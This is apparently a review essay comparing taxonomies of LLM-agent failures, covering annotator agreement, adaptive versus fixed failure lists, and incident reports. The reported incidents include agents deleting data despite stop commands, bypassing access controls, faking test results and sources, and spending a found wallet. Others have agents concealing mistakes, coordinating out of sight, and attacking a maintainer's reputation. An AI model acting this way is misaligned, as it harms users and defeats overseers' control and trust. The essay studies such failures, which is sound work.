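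Li, Bahsoon and Chen's own taxonomy did well on a later test. They had built it from research papers, then added types for recurring GitHub failures that did not fit. After freezing it, they searched for newer papers and found 12, which reported 69 failures. All but one fit an existing type. The exception was "context collapse", for which they suggested a possible new type. However, several failures came from the same paper, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The 65 types also include general codes for failures not described in enough detail for a specific label, which makes a high fit easier to reach.

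The test was also easier because the new cases, like the first ones, came from research papers. The mix of agent failures had differed considerably between papers and GitHub bug reports. Planning failures made up 8.1% of the cases from papers and 0.7% of those from GitHub, while failures of outside tools and services made up 2.8% and 26.3%, respectively. "Input formatting failure" appeared 65 times on GitHub and never in the papers. A taxonomy built only from the papers might well have lacked this category, and testing it on more papers might never have revealed the gap.

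Small tests are more informative about broad categories than about narrow ones. The taxonomy in the study of communication failures has 6 top-level categories, 11 below them and 26 specific labels. Random samples of 50 trajectories recovered every category at the two broader levels but only 80.8% of the specific labels, or about 21 of the 26. Reaching 99.2% took 2,000 trajectories. These samples came from the same pool as the taxonomy, so a new product could require even more. By this measure, a test with 45 or 69 cases can support a taxonomy's main headings, but many of its specific labels may not appear.

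### Which labels people can assign

A category can fit a case and still be hard to recognize. For ATBench, Li and colleagues gave the full definitions and 50 unsafe trajectories to three computer science graduate students with a background in agent safety research. The students worked independently, and the developers compared their answers with the benchmark's final labels.

| Dimension | Categories | Students | AgentDoG 1.5 (4B) | GPT-5.4 |
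|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 8 | 84.7% | 75.2% | 33.6% |
| Failure mode | 14 | 67.3% | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| Harm | 10 | 84.7% | 62.9% | 30.2% |

The students' figures are raw agreement rates, not corrected for chance. If every category were equally common, they would correspond to kappas of about 0.83 for risk source, 0.65 for failure mode and 0.83 for harm. Failure mode still scores lower after this correction, so its longer list of categories explains little of the difference. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to categories with similar meanings. In their example, an agent sends a supplier payment to an account in another company's name. The final label is failure to validate a tool's output, but the agent also spent money without checking with the user, which fits the definition of "unconfirmed or over-privileged action".

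A complete diagnosis needs all three labels. The published totals imply that the students matched all three in between 37% and 67% of their attempts, depending on how often their errors fell on the same trajectories. The versions for OpenClaw and Codex may be even harder to label, because several of their added failure modes overlap with existing ones.

The earlier audit of the whole benchmark did not reveal this weakness. Its reviewers changed 64 risk-source labels, 67 failure-mode labels and 34 harm labels, so failure-mode labels seemed about as reliable as risk-source labels. But the reviewers only checked whether the trajectory supported a proposed label. When two failure modes are plausible, a reviewer can accept the one proposed, while someone labeling without a proposal may choose the other. Teams that measure agreement by having a second person check the first person's labels are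 likely to overestimate it for the same reason.

### Which labels models can assign

The order of difficulty is the same for models. The table's figures for the guard model come from *AgentDoG 1.5*, whose 4-billion-parameter version had the best average score of the models tested. That version came within ten percentage points of the students on risk source but identified only 27.5% of failure modes. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model OpenAI released in March 2026, did much worse on all three dimensions. Newer general models may do better.

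The guard model leads partly because it was trained on trajectories generated from the same taxonomy. The scores also come from the original benchmark, so they do not measure whether the model can assign the categories added for OpenClaw and Codex.

Recognizing that a trajectory is unsafe is a separate skill from identifying the cause. A version of AgentDoG 1.5 trained to do both correctly judged whether a trajectory was safe 78.4% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the standard version. But it identified the right risk source in only 24.1% of cases and the right failure mode in 9.5%.

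The models were especially poor at identifying risks that come from tools. GPT-5.4 recognized 73.8% of malicious user instructions, but it and two other general-purpose models scored near zero on malicious tools. An earlier AgentDoG model scored 24.0% on malicious tools. In one case, an attacker had hidden an instruction in a tool's description. All four models classified the trajectory as unsafe, but most attributed the risk to a more familiar source, such as unreliable information or the user's request. A comparison of tool ecosystems that relied on these models could therefore undercount the risks that third-party tools bring.

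AgentRx allows a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar systems. With the best settings for each set, a GPT-5 judge matched the human annotators' root cause in 47.0% of cases from τ-bench, 65.9% from Flash and 46.2% from Magentic-One, the three familiar systems, and in 59.3% of cases from the held-out set. Always guessing the most common category would have scored about a third in each set. The judge's accuracy on the held-out set was within the range for the familiar systems.

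The mix of failures may partly explain this result. In the τ-bench runs that Barke and colleagues broke down by category, the judge never identified an under-specified request, although this was the most common cause of failure. The held-out set had no such failures, so this weakness didn't lower the judge's score there. Results also depended on which model was the judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched at most 32.6% of the human labels in the held-out set, about the same as always guessing one category.

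### Agreement inside a team and outside it

In a pilot by Li, Bahsoon and Chen, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because annotators read fine-grained labels differently and had no clear rule for borderline cases. The researchers then rewrote the definitions and boundary rules and trained a second annotator on separate cases. This annotator labeled new cases without seeing the existing answers. Kappa for the specific failure type was 0.65 on the GitHub cases and 0.72 on those from papers, and it ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 across all the questions asked about each case.

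Clearer written rules probably account for much of that improvement, and anyone can use them. But annotators who train together also learn habits that they don't write down. In one trajectory that Barke and colleagues publish, a browsing agent scrolls through a site but does not find information for the date it needs. They label this a failure to follow the instructions or plan, which they define as ignoring directives. An outsider could just as easily conclude that the agent tried to follow its instructions and did not succeed.

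Written definitions can also be ambiguous. Barke and colleagues define "intent–plan misalignment" as misinterpreting the user's goal, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as forming the wrong plan from the correct intent. People who work together can discuss which meaning to use, but readers who have only the paper must guess, and they may guess differently.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to three failures in a system that forecasts prediction market outcomes. Two fit clearly, but only at the level of a broad group. In the third, several agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, and the nearest match was failure mode 2.4. The paper describes that mode as agents interpreting the same target differently, whereas MAST defines it as withholding information. Three cases are too few to measure anything, but the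 third shows that a label can be reused with a different meaning.

Agreement with a model can't replace an independent human check. On the GitHub failures, Li, Bahsoon and Chen report a kappa of 0.81 between their main annotator and a DeepSeek model, higher than the 0.65 between two people. The samples differed, since the model labeled all the failures and the second person labeled only 150. A language model also suggested labels during annotation, which may have made the human and model answers more similar.

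A single average can also hide differences between settings. BenchTrace reports agreement separately for each environment, with figures from 0.23 to 0.64. A team that tested only in the environment with the highest agreement would have had little reason to doubt its labels.

In a replication, researchers would give outside labelers the same trajectories and only the written definitions, then report the first round of labels, made before any training or discussion. AgentRx is a good candidate because its trajectories and labels are public. The labelers should be free to answer "none of these" and name the failure themselves, an option AgentRx already gives its model judge.

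The researchers would then compare the outsiders' labels with one another and with the published labels. If the outsiders agreed with one another but not with the published labels, the definitions would probably be missing a convention that the original team took for granted. If they also disagreed among themselves, either the definitions would be unclear or the cases would have several equally good labels. A replication on closed products would require their makers to release trajectories. The MAST study left out Manus because its trajectories were not available.

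## Do taxonomies built separately for each system converge?

AgentRx and MAST each applied one finished taxonomy to new systems. Another approach is to build a new taxonomy for each system and check whether the same categories recur. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) did this with an automated method called AdaMAST in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, and found that taxonomies for six kinds of task shared few categories. However, general failures recurred much more often than specific ones, and in tests on software repairs the fixed MAST taxonomy helped agents nearly as much as a tailored one.

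### The case for a separate list

Cemri also led the work on MAST, so this argument against fixed lists comes partly from people who wrote one. The argument is that nobody can write a complete list before seeing the system. An agent's role, such as checking another agent's answers, exists only once a developer has designed the system, so a general list cannot describe how that role goes wrong. A general list also leaves out the details of the task. For example, a programming agent might use a quick method that takes the best-looking option at each step when the problem needs a more thorough one. That description is more useful to a developer than a general label such as "reasoning error".

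AdaMAST builds its lists in four stages, without anyone writing categories or labeling trajectories. In the first stage, analysis, a language model reads a sample of the system's trajectories and notes the type of task, the common mistakes and the role each agent plays. A simple program also flags loops, refusals, tool errors and answers that stop too early.

The model then proposes categories under three fixed headings, which Cemri and colleagues call axes. The headings group problems by where a developer could fix them. System problems need a repair to the runtime, role problems need a change in what one agent does, and domain problems need more knowledge of the task. An agent that works alone may have no role categories, or its "roles" may be phases of work such as planning and verifying.

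In the next step, merging, the method removes duplicate categories, rejects those without evidence in the trajectories, and checks that every role and every part of the subject has some coverage. In 203 runs of the method, the median list shrank from 24 categories to 20.

The last stage is an agreement test. Four language models label five held-out trajectories and discuss their answers. The list passes if their average kappa reaches 0.75 and coverage reaches 0.70. If it fails, the method edits the list and tries again, for up to five rounds. The kappa measures agreement on broad areas of failure, so a list can pass even if the models often disagree about specific categories. It also measures agreement after the discussion and any edits to the list.

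### Six lists with little in common

The six lists differ greatly in length and in how many categories fall under each heading.

| Test | What the agents do | System categories | Role categories | Domain categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS | Solve programming problems | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Carry out tasks in a command line | 10 | 16 | 18 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer science questions | 6 | 0 | 10 |
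| TheoremQA | Solve graduate-level math problems | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| DROP | Answer questions about a text, often with arithmetic | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Marketplace | Negotiate in a simulated economy | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The average Jaccard overlap between two complete lists was only 0.14, compared with 0.47 for system categories alone. When Cemri and colleagues mapped each complete list to a fixed set of broad failures, such as looping or breaking the required format, the average overlap was 0.50.

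Individual pairs vary widely around these averages. MMLU-Pro and Marketplace have identical system categories (an overlap of 1.00), although one involves science questions and the other negotiation, while Frontier-CS and DROP share none. Much of the divergence comes from Frontier-CS, whose system failures mainly concern tools and software dependencies. Its five pairs average 0.16, compared with 0.62 for the other ten. Systems that do similar work do not always overlap more. Terminal-Bench overlaps more with MMLU-Pro, which involves science questions (0.63), than with Frontier-CS, which involves programming problems (0.25).

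The average overlap of 0.14 is weaker evidence that the taxonomies differ than it seems. Suppose the system categories matched as fully as the lengths of the lists allow, and no role or domain categories matched. MMLU-Pro and Marketplace would then share six of 24 categories, an overlap of 0.25, and the average across all 15 pairs would be 0.14. The reported figure could therefore arise even if the general failures were the same everywhere. It is low largely because the lists contain so many task-specific categories. AdaMAST is designed to produce these, so "physical law violation" was likely to appear on the list for science questions but not on the one for negotiation.

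### Would two lists for the same system agree?

Cemri and colleagues do not explain how they decided that two categories were the same. They do not seem to have compared the lists in the table directly, because some of the published overlaps would then be impossible. TheoremQA and DROP have four system categories each, so their overlap could be 0.33 or 0.60, but not the reported 0.50. Ten of the 15 pairs have the same problem. All 15 figures would fit if the researchers had first grouped the categories under eight broader labels, although the counts and overlaps could also come from different versions of the lists. If they did group them, the 0.47 measures agreement on broad labels, which would explain why it is so close to 0.50.

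Some of the agreement may also come from the model that wrote the taxonomies. AdaMAST suggests likely system failures first, then keeps those it finds evidence for in individual trajectories. Two unrelated systems could end up with the same categories because both taxonomies began with the same suggestions.

The most important missing number is the overlap between two lists built for the same system, which is the baseline for judging the 0.14 overlap between lists for different systems. Cemri and colleagues report the lengths of some repeated lists, which limit how high that overlap could be. For TheoremQA, AdaMAST produced 13 categories from five trajectories and 21 from 40 trajectories. Even if the longer list contained every category in the shorter one, the overlap would be only 13/21, or 0.62.

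A longer experiment on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, began with 36 categories and ended with 16, so the two lists could overlap by at most 0.44. Part of that change reflected real changes in the agents, which were repeatedly rewritten during the experiment.

AdaMAST also produced lists for two coding agents, Claude Code and SWE-agent, on software repairs from the same benchmark. This is the closest the study comes to comparing products, but it doesn't report how much the two lists overlap. Claude Code's list includes "edit overbroad patch footprint", meaning a repair that changes unrelated files or adds unnecessary rewrites, and SWE-agent's includes "unclean patch contents". These appear to describe similar faults, but the first is a role category and the second is a domain category, so comparing the lists one category type at a time would miss the match.

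### Does a tailored list work better?

A tailored list could still be worth having if it helped agents more than a general one. Cemri and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 repairs to real software. At set points, the agent paused, checked its recent steps against a list of failures, and tried to fix any it found. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each repair three times under each condition, and SWE-agent, running GPT-5, attempted each one once.

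| Agent | No self-check | Self-check without a list | Fixed MAST list | AdaMAST list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 64.0% | Not tested | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| SWE-agent | 50% | 60% | 68% | 70% |

The gap between the two lists is five successful attempts out of 150 for Claude Code and one repair out of 50 for SWE-agent. Either gap could easily be due to chance, and Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that MAST matches AdaMAST in some of these settings.

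MAST was written for groups of agents, but it seems to have helped two agents that each work alone. SWE-agent gained 20 percentage points over no self-check with AdaMAST and 18 with MAST, although ten of those points came from the self-check itself.

The best result for a tailored list comes from OlympiadBench, where a program repeatedly rewrote a group of agents based on a diagnosis of their failures. The final agents solved 91.9% of 655 new problems when the diagnosis came from AdaMAST, 89.5% when it came from MAST, and 87.9% when it came from comments without a list. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap could be smaller or larger in a repeat.

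If the tailoring matters, a list from the wrong domain should do worse. In the first of two tests of this, Cemri and colleagues used three lists to guide the rewriting of agents for MMLU-Pro. The agents scored 37.8% with the MMLU-Pro list, 35.6% with the TheoremQA list and 33.3% with the Frontier-CS list, which is the order their argument predicts. However, agents rewritten with the MMLU-Pro list had scored 42.5% on the same benchmark in the main experiment. That 4.7-point difference between experiments is slightly larger than the 4.5-point gap between the best and worst lists here.

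The second test used Terminal-Bench. Each of three agents had made five attempts at every task, and an automated judge used a list of failures to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. The table shows how often the judge picked a successful attempt.

| Source of the list | Terminus-2 | Claude Code | ForgeCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (the right domain) | 73.0% | 72.4% | 87.6% |
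| OlympiadBench | 74.2% | 72.4% | 88.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.9% | 72.4% | 87.6% |
| Frontier-CS | 73.0% | 70.1% | 87.6% |
| MAST | 68.5% | 69.0% | 88.8% |

A list from competition problems did at least as well as the list for command-line work. Cemri and colleagues explain that the judge can ignore unhelpful categories and rely on general signs of trouble, such as the number of errors. For Terminus-2, cutting the list from the right domain from 44 categories to five made no difference to the score. On two of the three agents, every AdaMAST list beat MAST, including those from the wrong domain, so their advantage here cannot come from a close fit to the system.

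It is also unclear whether agents need categories for this purpose. In a small test on TheoremQA, agents averaged 56.7% with AdaMAST's categories and 61.1% with a prose summary of the same diagnosis, a difference within the variation between runs. Cemri and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from reading the trajectories once and reusing the result, and they do not claim that labels work better than prose.

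### Broad lists can contain narrow ones

The taxonomies' length and level of detail also affect how much they overlap. The 65-type taxonomy by Li, Bahsoon and Chen has a counterpart for all 14 MAST failure modes, but even if each mode matched a different type, the overlap would be only 14/65, or 0.22. In the other direction, most of their GitHub failures had no counterpart in MAST, so coverage depends on which taxonomy is mapped onto the other.

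AdaMAST's results include a similar case with TRAIL, a set of 117 trajectories in which agents used tools to answer general questions. Experts had labeled the trajectories with a hand-written taxonomy of 20 categories. AdaMAST generated 29 categories from the same trajectories without seeing the labels. An automated judge matched 28 of the 29 (97%) to a TRAIL category, even though the two lists used different names and levels of detail.

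Some of the matches look forced. The judge put both "tracker incomplete instrumentation coverage" and "entity identity collapse" under "incorrect problem identification", although their names suggest different mistakes. It put at least 22 of the new categories into just five of the old ones. A developer who used only the TRAIL labels could record most failures but would lose much of the detail.

That detail may help with labeling. When four language models labeled the trajectories, their kappa with the experts on three broad areas of failure was 0.516 with the TRAIL list and 0.682 with the AdaMAST list. This is the clearest evidence that a tailored list can describe failures better, especially since the experts had used the TRAIL list. But the higher figure includes any label that at least one of the four models chose, and it falls to 0.500 if two must agree. On TRAIL's 20 specific categories,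 agreement with the experts was only about 0.34, even with a stricter procedure that required evidence and discussion.

### One list for many benchmarks

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, built a single list of failure types from failures pooled across many benchmarks. They had adapted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format, so they could give the same tasks to different models and runtimes. Copies of a language model each read one failed trajectory and described the cause in a sentence. The researchers grouped these sentences into 16 failure types, although their appendix defines 18.

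Two panels of three people then labeled 182 failed runs. Only 12 of the 18 types reached a kappa of 0.5 between the panels, and the first panel never used three of the other six. When an automated judge applied the 12 types, only six reached a kappa of 0.5 with the human labels. Pooling failures produced a short list, but neither the panels nor the automated judge applied all of it consistently.

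The judge labeled nearly 5,900 failed runs on hard tasks. For two of the three models, the table shows the share of runs with each of the six more reliable types. Terminus-2 is a general runtime that works with any model.

| Failure type | GPT-5.4 in Codex | GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong short answer | 27.3% | 26.6% | 26.4% | 23.2% |
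| Specific bug in the code | 20.2% | 18.8% | 22.5% | 17.7% |
| Passed the tests provided but failed hidden ones | 9.6% | 4.9% | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| Delivered nothing | 1.4% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Blocked by missing data, software or network access | 3.5% | 9.3% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Invalid code syntax | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

Wrong answers and bugs in the code are the most common types in every column. The runtime affects the other types more. GPT-5.4 got blocked nearly three times as often in Terminus-2 as in Codex, perhaps because Terminus-2 offers only a command line, without built-in image or web tools. Failures on hidden tests halved when GPT-5.4 moved to Terminus-2 but became more common when Claude Opus 4.6 did. A company could use the same labels for both runtimes, but it could not assume that changing the runtime would affect every model in the same way.

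Some failed runs also received no label. A run could receive up to three labels, yet the shares for all 12 types add up to only 79% to 86%, depending on the model and runtime, so at least 14% of the failed runs in every group were unlabeled. Some of these probably belonged to a type that the judge missed or that the researchers had dropped, and others may have failed in ways nobody had described.

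Some runs fail because the task is broken, not because the agent made a mistake. When Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest candidate tasks, they rejected about a third as broken. In four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark, the test waited for an event that never happened, and one agent spent 36 hours receiving empty notifications. A method that derives categories directly from trajectories could record such a defect as a new type of agent failure.

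### What ordinary test runs leave out

Neither study is mainly about safety. Three of AdaMAST's six lists come from question-answering tests, and none comes from a browser agent or a personal assistant. Most of the categories describe task errors, such as an arithmetic mistake or an unfinished derivation. One category for security tasks in Terminal-Bench, "defensive pivoting", counts an agent's shift from attack to defense as a failure, though a safety team might prefer that behavior. Harbor-Index, like AgentRx, could miss an agent that leaked a password while completing its task, because its judge read only failed runs.

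A list written from ordinary runs is also likely to miss rare risks. AdaMAST used 50 runs to write a list for an agent that answers questions about office documents. If a failure occurs in one run in 100, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing it. Indirect prompt injection may not appear in any sample unless somebody attacks the agent. A fixed list can include such risks because its authors can draw on attacks and accidents elsewhere.

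*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to start with trajectories from their own system rather than preset categories such as planning or tool use. But it also describes an early taxonomy, built for one project, that left out the project's most common failures, although public taxonomies had related categories. The labels were not published, so readers can't check the counts. Still, the example suggests that developers should compare their own taxonomy with a public one before relying on it.

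The two approaches can work together. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, includes a procedure for finding new failure modes beyond those in a fixed taxonomy. A company could use a public list to cover rare risks and make comparisons, add categories from its own agent's trajectories, and link each addition to the closest public category. For example, the makers of a personal assistant might record "reply sent to the wrong family chat" under a general category for misdirected messages. They could then compare how often this happens with how often an email agent misaddresses mail, and still know which part of the assistant to fix.

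## What do incident reports from different products have in common?

Incident reports can reveal rare failures that a sample of ordinary test runs would miss. Reports about coding agents, personal assistants and browser agents describe many of the same failures: agents go beyond what the user asked, destroy data that is hard to restore, and give false accounts of their work. However, most of the detailed reports concern coding agents, and a taxonomy built from them has no category for some failures of other agents.

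### What developers reported on GitHub

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) is the largest study of coding-agent failures. It draws on GitHub, where developers share code and post public "issues" about bugs. The study gathered 16,586 issues about models and tools for writing code. Three language models voted on which issues might describe a safety failure, which left 789 for people to read. The readers removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs that caused no wider damage, and confirmed 547 safety failures. The study covers harm from ordinary work, not attacks.

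Al Hasan and Biswas sorted the failures into 33 risk types under seven dimensions. The dimensions cover damage to the system, security and privacy, whether the code works, honesty toward the user, how easy the code is to maintain, obedience to instructions, and legal or ethical problems such as copied code. One issue can belong to several types. The table shows the eight most common types, with the number of research papers that covered each.

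| Risk type | What the agent does | Issues | Share of issues | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint and instruction violation | Ignores an explicit instruction or limit | 221 | 40.4% | 2 |
| Destructive operation | Permanently deletes data, code or system files without authorization | 134 | 24.5% | 0 |
| Authorization bypass | Gets around an access control or permission boundary | 100 | 18.3% | 0 |
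| Contextual forgetting | Loses track of the project's state or the session's rules | 89 | 16.3% | 1 |
| Deception | Claims to have done something, with no evidence that it did | 86 | 15.7% | 0 |
| Fabrication | Forges evidence, such as a fake log | 53 | 9.7% | 0 |
| False assurance | Presents unsafe or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% | 0 |
| Secrets leakage | Exposes passwords or other sensitive data | 44 | 8.0% | 13 |

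"Deception" and "fabrication" describe what the agent wrote and imply nothing about intent.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures (60%) as high or critical on a five-point scale. A high rating means severe damage that takes a lot of manual work to repair, and a critical rating means immediate, irreversible harm. In one critical case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session. In another, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud hosting for a small development database. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

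More than 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup. This may be because developers use agents most for these tasks, and Al Hasan and Biswas caution that they cannot tell from their data how risky each task is.

The paper counts come from 185 studies of AI-generated code. Only two papers covered any of the three most common risk types, while ten covered copyright violation, which appeared in one issue. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that researchers have concentrated on the risks of older code-completion tools. That is probably right, but their search makes the gap look larger than it is, because it covered 22 conferences through 2025 and kept only papers mainly about code generation. OWASP and Microsoft published their agent taxonomies outside those conferences, and both OWASP's agentic top ten and its threats document already cited the Replit database deletion.

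### How much of the evidence comes from one product?

Al Hasan and Biswas do not say how many of the 547 failures came from each product. They acknowledge that a few actively developed tools, such as Claude Code, account for much of the total. All 19 issues they cite by number come from Claude Code's tracker.

The 13 repositories include Claude Code and Qwen-Code, which are agents that developers can run. Most of the others, such as those for Code Llama and StarCoder, host models without a runtime, so Claude Code probably accounts for a large majority of the failures.

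The study originally included six agent frameworks, among them OpenHands, SWE-agent and Aider. Al Hasan and Biswas dropped them because the frameworks' issue trackers mostly contained usage and tool problems rather than failures of the underlying model. This makes sense in a study of models, but it removed the products that would have allowed a comparison between runtimes, and it may also have removed failures that a runtime caused. When Al Hasan and Biswas traced the origin of 15 failures, they attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it. Fifteen cases are too few to estimate a share, but they suggest that a different runtime would change the mix of failures.

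The mix also changed over time. Contextual forgetting fell from 16 of 99 labels (about 16%) in October 2025 to 7 of 179 (about 4%) in December. Al Hasan and Biswas think newer models with longer context may be the reason, but the issues rarely record which version the developer was using.

The study also does not test whether its categories transfer, because the annotators kept adding types as they read the issues. Two annotators agreed with the lead author at kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 on samples of 30 and 39 issues, but only after labeling 100 issues together.

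### Collections that include other products

Two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, collect AI incidents, mostly from news reports. The AIAAIC repository has a tag for "agentic" cases. The AI Incident Database's *LLM-integrated code assistants* groups incidents involving coding tools, including the Replit deletion and a case in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted most of a startup founder's files.

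Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, used both databases to build a taxonomy of failures in interactions between agents and people. They found 950 candidates among 3,754 records and kept the 695 in which a deployed agent had caused harm or failed someone who used or encountered it. The databases overlap only partly. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 appeared in one database, 16 in the other, and six in both.

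The sample includes chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot, a broader range than the term "agent" usually implies. In 453 of the 695 incidents, the user took part in every step, which Wang and colleagues call low autonomy. In the other 242, the system made and acted on decisions itself, which they call high autonomy. Even this group includes a fatal Autopilot crash from 2016, long before language models could use tools.

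The taxonomy has 12 failure modes, and one incident can have several.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | High autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 88 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 | 0.92 |
| Limited visibility | Users cannot see what the agent has done, is doing or plans to do | 38 | 19 | 0.85 |
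| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 | 0.85 |
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what users thought they had delegated | 261 | 91 | 0.89 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 38 | 0.80 |
| No timely intervention | People see the failure too late to stop it | 60 | 54 | 0.91 |
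| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person does not work | 42 | 17 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Accumulated behavioral drift | The agent's behavior shifts over repeated use | 56 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Old permissions carry over into new activities | 44 | 28 | 0.89 |
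| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support or judgment | 54 | 5 | 0.81 |

Boundary violation is the most common mode, accounting for 37.6% of all incidents and the same share of high-autonomy incidents. In the GitHub study, constraint violation was the most common type, at 40.4%. Both collections suggest that agents often do things their users did not want. The percentages are probably close by coincidence, because neither sample is random and the definitions differ. An action is a constraint violation only if it breaks an explicit instruction, while a boundary violation can be anything beyond what the user believed they had requested.

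The kappas come from 139 incidents that two of the researchers labeled independently, after more than 16 rounds of revising the definitions. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 records that their search had not picked up and found 23 that belonged in the study, all of which fit an existing mode. With so few cases, the true share of incidents that fit no existing mode could still be as high as about 13%. The same check implies that their search missed roughly 230 relevant incidents across the two databases.

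All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy, so the categories seem to survive a large change in how agents work. They survive partly because they describe what people could know or do, not what the agent did. Five incidents in which an agent deleted data show the difference:

| What the agent deleted | Mode it illustrates |
|---|---|
| A folder of family photos (Claude Cowork) | Limited visibility |
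| A live database during a freeze (Replit) | Insufficient control |
| A database and its backups in about nine seconds (Cursor) | No timely intervention |
| More than 200 emails despite stop commands (OpenClaw) | Intervention or handoff failure |
| An entire drive partition, bypassing the recycle bin (Google Antigravity) | No effective repair |

Al Hasan and Biswas's taxonomy would put all five modes under destructive operations. That label is more useful to an engineer who wants to block dangerous commands, but the separate modes better help a designer decide when to ask for approval or where to put a stop button.

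Wang and colleagues argue that the way a company configures an agent shapes its failures more than the model does, especially how much the agent is set up to do before a person is involved again. This is plausible, but their evidence compares different incidents, and no comparison holds the model and task constant. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so some of the differences could come from newer systems or changes in what journalists cover.

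### Reports from inside the companies

In September 2026, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting when its models pursue unintended goals. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports. An agent that could not find earnings figures for a California county made them up. Another had solved a problem with code but needed to cite a web page, so it uploaded a file and cited that. Several agents used an internal software repository as a message board to ask one another for help.

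By October 16, the list had grown to 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In another test, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. It first questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned."

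Many of these incidents happened during training or testing. They are good evidence of what OpenAI's models sometimes do with tools, but they are little help in estimating how often Codex or Atlas fails for customers.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case on deception and on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. In 25 cases, the agent showed at least some of both. In the GitHub issues, developers also describe agents that made unauthorized changes and then misreported them. But METR includes only deliberate acts, so its catalog would leave out an assistant that emailed the wrong Maria by mistake.

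### Do the coding categories fit other products?

Thirteen of Al Hasan and Biswas's risk types concern the code an agent writes, such as calls to nonexistent functions. These types make little sense for an agent that only answers email, but they account for only about 15% of the labels. The most common types, including ignored instructions and false claims of success, could apply to almost any agent.

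The table applies their definitions to 16 incidents from the other collections.

| Product | Fits | Needs stretching | Has no place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other coding agents | Replit: deleted a database and faked test results. Cursor: deleted a database and its backups | Amazon's Kiro: skipped a two-person check by using an engineer's permissions | — |
| OpenClaw | Deleted emails despite stop commands | — | Published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code |
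| Other assistants | Claude Cowork: deleted family photos | An agent with access to a gym's booking system: removed a stranger from a waitlist. Alexa: sent a private conversation to the wrong person | — |
| Browser agent (OpenAI's Operator) | — | Bought eggs after a request to find cheap ones | — |
| OpenAI's internal agents | Got around a website's access controls. Invented earnings figures. Faked a web source | Spent money from a wallet it had found. Wrote notes telling itself to conceal mistakes | Wrote notes rejecting its role. Used a software repository as a message board |

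Seven incidents fit the list, six fit only if it is read loosely, and three don't fit at all. The incidents show where the list falls short, but the counts don't measure its coverage, because the sample includes only incidents that somebody found striking enough to publish. The list works well when an agent destroys its user's data, gets past a barrier or invents evidence, whichever product is involved.

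Most of the other incidents involve money, permissions or people outside the conversation. According to Wang and colleagues, the coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, then deleted and recreated a computing environment, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The list covers the deletion but not the real fault, which was giving Kiro the engineer's permissions. "Authorization bypass" doesn't fit because it requires the agent to circumvent an access control, and Kiro already had access. Since Kiro is a coding agent, the poor fit isn't a result of moving to a new kind of product.

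Similarly, in the gym incident, an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waitlist and could not restore the member's place. A label for deleting user data could loosely cover this, but it would not show that the person harmed had never used the agent.

The gap is even clearer for messages sent to the wrong person. In 2018, Alexa recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. "Secrets leakage" covers the exposure of private information, but not the choice of recipient. If Alexa had sent a shopping list instead, no label would apply. The OpenClaw version of ATBench does have a category for misrouted messages.

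An agent built on OpenClaw submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting tool, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched the volunteer and published a hostile post accusing him of discrimination. Although OpenClaw is a personal assistant, the agent was doing a coding agent's job. The GitHub taxonomy has a type for offensive code, but none for damage to somebody's reputation. As with ATBench's additions, the missing category depends on what the agent can do, not on its product type.

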